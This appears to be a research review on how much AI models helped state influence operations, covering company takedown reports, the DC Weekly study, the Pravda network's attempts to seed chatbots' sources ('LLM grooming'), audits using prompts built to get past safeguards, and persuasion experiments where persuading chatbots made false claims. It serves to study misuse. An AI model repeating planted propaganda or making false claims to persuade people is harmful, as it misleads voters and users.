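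The three Iranian operations used Claude heavily for planning. At the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry, an operator used Claude to draft a nine-part portfolio of influence projects abroad and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Dozens of activists there repackaged public reports from the security services under personas with no visible link to them. Paid campaigns spread this material through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. At the Bina Cultural Observatory, an official used Claude to write in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the network attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND.

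Anthropic rated these operations Category Three because it saw channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards spreading the content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, and on other platforms. Those channels would probably carry state propaganda anyway, so their posts are weak evidence that the content reached anyone new.

Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no engagement from real people. Anthropic found that the material reached the most real people where state media distributed it, through FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television. This is consistent with the research on Russian television in Ukraine, where the effect depended on an established audience.

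The cases of four people who worked on content for Russian state media show how hard it is to turn that finding into a measure of uplift. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn local news into Russian-language articles and amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 election. Another, an employee of a state-owned outlet, had Claude write captions, headlines and voice-over scripts, and at least some of that text went on air. The published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from one Telegram post with about 2,000 views to a broadcast. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' total output involved Claude. A television channel has to fill its schedule with or without AI, so AI could add nothing to its reach even if its audience is large.

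### OpenAI's cases in 2026

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China. The operators of one were probably employees of a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. They posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, then posted them on X next to links to real news stories. OpenAI did not assign this campaign a category but found no evidence of meaningful breakout.

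The other campaign criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI rated the campaign Category One. OpenAI found it ironic that both groups used American AI to attack American AI policy, and does not know why they chose it over a Chinese model. If a Chinese model would have done the job equally well, ChatGPT added almost nothing, even to the campaigns' output.

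A more elaborate operation came from Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed expert, who had not known the site was using her name, and found others who had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* identifies at least three of the council's current and former experts on the list, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank.

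The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, not to write its articles. One article called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light, instead of the "traffic-light coalition". ChatGPT would very likely have caught the mistake, but the operators apparently didn't use it to check the article. Their posts drew few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

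### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI gave its first high ratings in October 2026. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, named Bogus Bylines. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five and Bogus Bylines Category Four, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

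Dark Clark centred on the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The Russian operators appear to have controlled it through a fake persona called Mia Clark. They hired people in the region who, as far as OpenAI can tell, did not know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the Center published seems to have been original research by these employees rather than AI output.

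The operation also spread forgeries. In May 2026, by their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima under the name of the regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukraine and Poland. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. In Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. Press coverage is enough for Category Four, and the Polish politician's reaction could justify Category Five because it is attention from a prominent figure.

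The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a detailed account of OpenAI's findings. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that they used ChatGPT to translate and edit. Antoniuk reports exceptions in which the operators had ChatGPT produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

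So the model probably contributed to some of the forgeries that spread. But a script for a short recording is perhaps a page of text, which any competent Spanish speaker could write in an hour. Without ChatGPT, the operators would still have had their front organisation, their unwitting researchers and their email posing as an education authority. They would probably have received the same rating, but the writing would have taken longer. OpenAI thought that both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

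Breakout ratings do not account for what the operators could have done without the model, so AI may have contributed less to a Category Five operation than to a Category One operation whose operator could not have written the posts without it.

The two highest-rated Russian cases may also have a common origin. Anthropic linked the Bangui operator to Politology, Wagner's surviving influence branch. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any organisation but found signs of a connection to Politology. If both links are right, these operations came from the network that Yevgeny Prigozhin built, which had years of practice before generative AI. Other operators already have an audience. The Record describes an OpenAI case involving Rybar, a Russian media brand whose main Telegram channel has around 1.4 million subscribers. Anything ChatGPT wrote for that channel would have had a large potential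 readership that the channel had built without ChatGPT.

Bogus Bylines is better evidence of AI's usefulness. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told the broadcaster NPR that AI helped the operators write English that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Good English mattered more here than in a batch of comments because an editor had to accept each article. An open-weight model could probably have polished the prose too, so AI may have helped the operators a lot even if ChatGPT added little over a free model.

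The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category Two and the articles Category Four. The operators and the AI service were the same in both cases, but the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers. The comparison is close but imperfect, because people wrote much of the articles and articles differ from comments in other ways. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed over two and a half years, with those that place content in real media outlets tending to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

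### What the companies cannot see

An AI company sees only its own users. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to its service, and found the Bangui operation after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. Many operators also combine tools. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not produce images, so another company's model probably made them.

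An operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware does not appear in any company's logs, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises this approach. This makes uplift harder to estimate, because the takedown reports leave out operators who find a free model good enough, and those are the operators for whom a frontier model adds least.

Careless operators are easier to catch. The Iranian operators hid their location from Anthropic but kept naming their institutions in conversations with Claude. Someone who runs a campaign entirely through requests that look ordinary may never attract attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

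The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. Nine cases chosen this way cannot show what proportion of operations reach Category Four. OpenAI's two high ratings in October 2026 also do not establish that AI-assisted operations are becoming more effective, since they might reflect better investigators or just two unusually good operators.

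Commercial interests may also affect which cases the companies publish. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and it devoted half of its June report to a campaign against them that had almost no audience. Both companies also have a reason to emphasise how well they catch abuse. Their findings can still be correct, but the published cases may not be a representative sample.

Published material can also be hard to match to a company's logs. OpenAI found that an Iranian operator had generated articles with its models and apparently rephrased them before publication, possibly to evade detection. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published the Bangladeshi operation's output. When a company reports little engagement, the posts may have drawn little interest, or the successful ones may no longer have resembled the text in its logs.

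Operators' own records fill some of these gaps. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Sneer Review, an operation whose members used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own work. OpenAI found that the procedures in the review closely matched what the operation did on social media. Internal documents are less reliable on results, because people who report to a boss or a client want to look successful. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Istanbul firm's dashboards showed figures in the millions for a senior Malaysian official's account, but the firm was selling the service, and its software had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive.

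### How stable the ratings are

OpenAI has revised at least one of its ratings. In October 2024 it put Stop News, a Russian operation that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, in Category Three, largely because several British websites appeared to have "information partnerships" with the operation. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. A year after the first rating, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered it to Category Two.

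Stop News's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and its most popular TikTok video had 63,300. But OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the YouTube videos or that news media had cited them, and the operation's main X account had only 172 followers. If operations were rated by audience size, Stop News might have scored above some that now have a higher Breakout rating.

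The revision shows that content on a real outlet's website can look like a breakout even when nobody at the outlet decided to publish it, though one revision is not enough to estimate an error rate. Bogus Bylines has a milder version of this problem, because one of its fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review community posts before publication. Dark Clark's rating has firmer support, because fact-checkers and government officials publicly responded to its claims.

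Anthropic's ratings are hard to reconcile. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. The Malaysian operation also used several platforms without breaking out, but Anthropic put it in Category Two. OpenAI's description of Category Two, activity on multiple platforms without significant breakout to authentic communities, fits both. The exiled Iranian movement got Category Two despite its television and satellite radio. The Bangui operation got Category Four partly because of its FM broadcasts, though local news outlets also carried its material. A difference of one category probably means very little, but the gap between the Kenyan posts and the Bangui radio station is large enough to take seriously.

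### Operations aimed at a few people

More consistent ratings on the Breakout Scale would not help with operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works badly where wide exposure is unnecessary. One example is a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025, which used fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. Anthropic concluded from that case that investigators needed new ways to evaluate operations based on building relationships and joining communities.

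The paper proposes a framework that also covers one-to-one conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and "information inherent to models", which presumably means claims that a model has absorbed and repeats to users. Ideally, such a framework would help estimate the uplift from AI as well as the harm, but that is harder than adding categories.

Anthropic's Iranian opposition case shows why the criticism matters. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic's Category Two rating reflects only how the operation distributed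 its content, but a person in Iran who confides in such an account could face serious consequences even if few others see the exchange.

The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates had an even smaller intended audience. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, so that a government's position would seem to come from independent Sudanese witnesses. Reaching a few diplomats could matter more to that government than getting a million views on X. Anthropic writes in its overview that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but in the case study it writes that it cannot confirm the testimony reached its intended audience.

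Better models plausibly add more to sustained impersonation than to routine posting. A fake comment needs one passable sentence, but impersonating someone for weeks requires a consistent style, a memory of earlier conversations and quick replies in the right dialect. A skilled human impostor can do all of this with only a few people at a time, while a model could do it with hundreds. It could do so without producing a post that counts as a breakout.

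## Operations studied before and after they adopted AI

Takedown reports describe operations that already use AI, so they can't show how well the same operators did without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct field measurement. It compares articles from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, before and after the site's operators switched to a language model in 2023.

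### DC Weekly's switch to a language model

The operators of DC Weekly, a site whose reporters did not exist, used it to give invented stories a respectable source. It helped spread more than a dozen of them, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The operators also published a steady supply of ordinary news taken from other outlets, probably to make the site look genuine, and the study is mainly about this filler.

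Before anyone had exposed the site, the researchers downloaded nearly everything it had published. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. Until 20 September, the site copied every article from a small group of websites, largely the far-right American site the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. The operators replaced the original outlet's name and changed little else.

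Web searches for the wording of articles published from that day on found no earlier version. But many still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as pieces that other outlets, now mainly Fox News and Russian state media, had published the same day. One article from the first day contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included generated text about the model's instructions, such as to sound cynical about NATO or to favour Trump over Biden.

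| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day (busier pre-AI period = 1) | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic entropy of an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for guns, June and October | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for crime, June and October | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news, June and October | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news, June and October | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The site's output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch. Wack and colleagues therefore compared the AI period with the busier months before the slowdown, which gives a more cautious estimate of a 2.4-fold increase. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests whether output jumped at the switch by more than the trends on either side would predict. The jump was significant, but this is weaker evidence because the method relies heavily on the weeks just before the switch,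 when output was unusually low.

AI increased the site's output even though the operators had been copying articles, which takes almost no effort. This is probably because copying limited them to outlets that already had the slant they wanted. A model could add that slant to a Fox News story or translate a Russian one. It also scored possible source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose among them.

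To measure breadth, the researchers used software that sorted the site's vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally between two topics has an entropy of 0.69. The average entropy was higher after the switch for every number of topics the researchers tried, from 4 to 48.

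Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered a wider range of subjects, but this average measures how mixed the individual articles are. A site could cover fifty subjects and still score close to zero if each article kept to one. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth, and the scores in the table show that the site's focus changed. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which probably explains some of the extra international news. The increases in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

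For the survey, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods made people substantially more likely to agree. Those from the earlier period were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in credibility, 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, was also well within what chance could produce.

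The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the model's rewrites roughly matched text that those outlets had published for their own readers. However, the model was rewriting finished news stories, which is easier than writing propaganda from scratch. The sample was also small, at ten articles per period, so a few unusually strong or weak articles could have hidden a real difference.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The operators might have received more money or hired a better programmer that September. They may have slowed down over the summer because they were rebuilding the whole system, not just adding the model. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other internal changes. A similar site that kept copying articles would have made a useful comparison, but DC Weekly was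 the operation's only outlet that posed as American.

The study did not measure whether the extra articles attracted more readers. The yacht story spread widely, but it was a carefully constructed fiction, and nothing in the study suggests that the extra filler on the site helped it spread. The operation used GPT-3, which freely downloadable models have long since overtaken. The study is therefore evidence of uplift over using no AI, and an operator could now get the same benefit without a frontier model.

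### Two views of what AI changed

DC Weekly used AI to publish more. Investigators who looked across many operations disagree about whether that is typical.

In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine operations for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. They sorted the cases by who the operators pretended to be, how they behaved online and what they published. They found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but the material was usually poor and few real people engaged with it. CopyCop, a Russian operation that publishes AI-rewritten news much as DC Weekly did, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. A Chinese network called Falsos Amigos used AI to summarise and translate articles from the state broadcaster CGTN, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

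Shadow Play, one of Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's cases, is harder to dismiss than the others. This group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI-generated narration had published more than 4,500 videos by 2023 and gained 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video. They discount the views because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. That is a good reason for suspicion, but people often watch videos without commenting, so some of the audience may have been real.

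Their method may also make AI look clumsier than it is. Investigators recognise AI use from garbled text, watermarks or prompts that someone forgot to delete, so careless operators are the easiest to find, as they are in takedown reports.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about volume. The company trained machine learning models to find fake pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X, and compared the accounts active in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of posts fell by half over the period. The number of accounts did not increase much, staying between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. Among pro-Russia accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages used rose from two to six. Both groups of accounts posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia ones went quiet for a long stretch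 each day, as people do when they sleep.

Two Six Technologies sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits if fake accounts seem increasingly hard to spot. It published a summary and offers the full report on request. On average, 86 per cent of the accounts its models flagged were correctly flagged, and the models found 83 per cent of the accounts they should have found. If the models missed more accounts as the accounts became more human-like, some of the fall in posts could be due to those misses rather than a real change. X may also have removed the accounts that posted fastest, leaving the slower ones.

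The link to AI is also inferred. Two Six Technologies observed that accounts used more images and languages, but says only that they were "probably" using AI to translate. Accounts that used human translators and old cartoons would show the same pattern.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy looked at campaigns already known for using AI, across websites, YouTube and several social networks. Two Six Technologies looked at persistent accounts on X, whether or not they used AI, and excluded throwaway accounts that push a single story. An operator who set up 50 websites and promoted each story from a new account would look very productive in the first study but would not appear in the second. So AI may have increased the supply of websites and videos while the operators of persistent accounts on X became more careful.

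Both found little engagement. The typical account in the X data received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russia accounts each year, which had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. In 2026, 72 per cent of their posts were original, compared with 10 per cent across all the fake accounts. Most of the other accounts seem to exist to repeat what a few accounts write, as they might have done before AI.

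### Official and analytic assessments

In September 2024, US intelligence agencies similarly judged that generative AI had helped to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" without revolutionising them, according to *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Models have improved a great deal since, so the judgement is now mainly useful as a record of what AI had changed by then.

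*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) compares China and Russia. It was written for Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that advises European and NATO governments. Russian operators mostly use tools available on the open market and cannot spend much on building their own. Chinese operators can use domestic models, which the paper puts three to six months behind the best American ones. Most of the AI-assisted Chinese operations it covers drew very little real engagement, but there were exceptions, including anti-American articles in Spanish that operators placed in mainstream Latin American media.

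These findings affect the choice of baseline. If Hanhijärvi is right, a Chinese operator who lost access to ChatGPT could switch to a domestic model that is only slightly worse. A Russian operator would probably have to use a foreign open-weight model, which might be just as good for routine writing. The paper's data collection ended in September 2025, so it does not cover operations in 2026.

GoLaxy is a Chinese company with links to the security services. Leaked documents describe a GoLaxy system that profiles social media users and holds tailored conversations with them. Hanhijärvi treats the documents as evidence that China has used the technology on Taiwan and Hong Kong, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of Graphika write that they have not seen compelling evidence of a campaign that sophisticated. Both views could be partly right, because GoLaxy may have a working product that does much less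 than the company tells its customers.

The strongest case for a large effect comes from Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, argues in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) that AI accelerated what Iran already did and did not create new capabilities, but it considers propaganda the area where AI helped Iran most.

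The best-known examples are videos that portray Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures. A group called Explosive Media made them, and one of its representatives told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. The group says AI lets it produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours, which, if true, is probably much faster than animating by hand. This uplift also differs in kind from the one at DC Weekly, because it depends on tools that generate video and voices.

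Iranian diplomats also posted AI-generated memes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, found that their accounts gained nearly a billion views and 22 million likes in 50 days, about 30 times their pre-war baseline. But embassies posting openly under their own names are not running an influence operation in the sense used here, which requires concealment. International attention to Iran also grew when the war began, so some of the increase would have happened without AI.

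A covert campaign in the same war is more relevant. The company Cyabra identified 47 fake accounts whose AI-generated videos of military funerals and grieving American families gained over 40 million views, an average of about 850,000 per account. Hundreds of the videos probably came from two or three prompts. If most of the viewers were real, this campaign reached far more people than nearly all of Graphika's cases. View counts are easy to inflate, though, and emotional footage would have attracted attention during a war even if AI had not made it.

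These assessments mostly agree that AI has sped operations up without transforming them. But they aren't independent, because Hanhijärvi, Recorded Future and Graphika all draw on OpenAI's case reports, and the first two also use Google's. If AI companies tend to miss the most capable operators, all three assessments will underestimate those operators too.

### Which kinds of uplift researchers have measured

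The best-supported effect of adopting AI is higher output. DC Weekly published more after it adopted AI, and several of Graphika's cases show the same pattern, though the X data suggest that output does not rise in every operation. The effect on cost has not been measured. Wack and colleagues did not know what the operators spent, so estimates of the savings have to rely on assumptions about wages and editing time.

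The DC Weekly survey suggests that using a model can increase output without lowering quality, but it does not show that AI made the propaganda better. The evidence on concealment is mixed, and nobody can count the operations that AI helped stay hidden. Leftover notes and prompts helped expose DC Weekly and CopyCop, while slower and more varied posting may have helped accounts on X survive.

None of these studies isolates AI's effect on reach, and none measures its effect on votes or policy. They either compare operations that use AI with operations that don't, or only describe what operators did with it. To measure what a frontier model adds, a study would need to compare two similar operations, one using a frontier model and the other a good free one. No one has published such a comparison of real operations.

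### The Pravda network and chatbots' sources

The Pravda network is a Russian campaign that may be aimed at influencing the output of other people's AI models. It consists of many websites that republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on Tigerweb in 2025.

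The network published about 3.6 million articles across 150 domains, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, dates that figure to 2024. Pulse-Z, a European news site, cites an ISD count of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. These figures are rough, since 6,000 articles a day would total only about 2.2 million in 2024, not 3.6 million.

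Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network's aim as influencing chatbots rather than persuading readers directly. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. A developer might train a model on the network's articles, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question. The operators do not need access to the model, only websites and something to publish, though NewsGuard says that AI wrote many of the articles. The network also serves to bring sanctioned outlets' material to audiences those outlets can no longer reach.

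Audits of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims have produced very different results. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of answers and debunked them in 48.2 per cent. A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots the following month. Of 416 answers, 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed.

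The choice of questions explains much of the gap. In the second audit, almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers call this lack of coverage a data void, and they criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safeguards. NewsGuard replies that this is deliberate, because some users have an agenda and some are propagandists.

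*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions can affect the result. The study chose only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media ignored. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 per cent of answers. When they repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true 28 per cent of the time and Mistral 48 per cent, or in about 20 and 34 per cent of all their answers on contested or false claims.

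Data voids and deliberate manipulation are generally compatible explanations. Every newly invented story begins in a data void because no reliable outlet has covered it yet, and a propagandist can exploit that void just by publishing first. Judging the Pravda network requires knowing whether its 20,000 articles a day mislead chatbots more than a few well-placed pages would, which none of these audits tested.

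Chatbots are fairly good at debunking false stories that fact-checkers have already covered. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. NPR also found that ordinary search results left false claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and that the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either.

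The largest audit suggests that the Pravda network contributes little to what AI assistants show voters. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1 per cent of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise as the election approached. The answers were generally factual but rarely labelled state-owned sources as such.

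Removing the network's sites from search results might therefore change answers less than one would expect. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. Claude still agreed with the false or contested claims about as often as it did without the list, although 34 answers are too few to detect a modest difference.

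## What persuasion experiments show

Researchers who study real operations can't control who sees the material, so they rarely learn whether it changed anyone's mind. In an experiment, researchers decide who reads a message or talks to a chatbot, so they can measure its effect directly. But they also pay participants to read or chat, so experiments don't test whether an operation can get people's attention, which most real operations fail to do.

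### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an article from the campaign against the defence treaty persuades people. They recruit 2,000 farmers, and a computer randomly picks half of them to read it. The other half, the control group, read something unrelated. Everyone then rates their support for the treaty from 0 to 100. Because chance decided who read the article, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and the persuasion effect is the difference between them:

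Effect = average rating with the message − average rating without it

If the readers average 45 and the others average 55, the article lowered support by 10 points. A farmer who moves from 80 to 70 still supports the treaty, so this does not mean that 10 per cent of readers switched sides. Other researchers ask a yes-or-no question, in which case an effect of 10 percentage points means that ten more people in every hundred gave the other answer. Both measures appear in published studies and are easy to confuse.

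### GPT-3 and real propaganda

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) compared six English-language articles, probably from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, with articles that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote to make the same points. It tested both on more than 8,000 American adults. About 24 per cent of people who read no article agreed with an article's main claim, compared with about 47 per cent of those who read the original and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the instructions and picked the best results, the AI articles were at least as persuasive as the originals.

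GPT-3 was released in 2020, and DC Weekly's operators used it too. The survey of their articles likewise found little difference between copied and AI-written text. So an operator who only wants articles as persuasive as existing propaganda has not needed a frontier model for years. In comments republished as ISPR's *Study: AI propaganda is dangerously persuasive* (2024), Goldstein also warned against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

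### Conversations with a chatbot

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to what a reader says. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such conversations persuade people, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points towards the model's side, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them about 7. For GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

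*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring was much more persuasive than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of the advantage of conversation is probably more reliable because their sample was very large, but the advantage may vary with the model and the topic.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change views of candidates before national elections. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles each talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations lasted roughly six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Brewminate reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris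 on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over 2 points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about 10 points. The chatbots argued mainly from facts and evidence, but some of their claims were false, and in all three countries those that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The small effect in America is consistent with field experiments on campaigning, in which voters who already knew the candidates were hard to persuade. Opinions moved by 10 to 14 points when the researchers asked Americans about legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which fewer people presumably have fixed views.

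### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

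| Persuader | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The tool didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

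The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This limits what an influence operation can gain. A persona posing as a farmer does not seem real if it replies with 300 words in under a second, and participants did rate the slowed-down AI as more human. An operator whose fake personas have to pass as people would probably get an effect closer to that of the slower version. The AI would still match a coached debater, and the operator could run thousands of conversations at once. But small free models can also write quickly and at length, so much of AI's advantage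 over people does not depend on having a frontier model.

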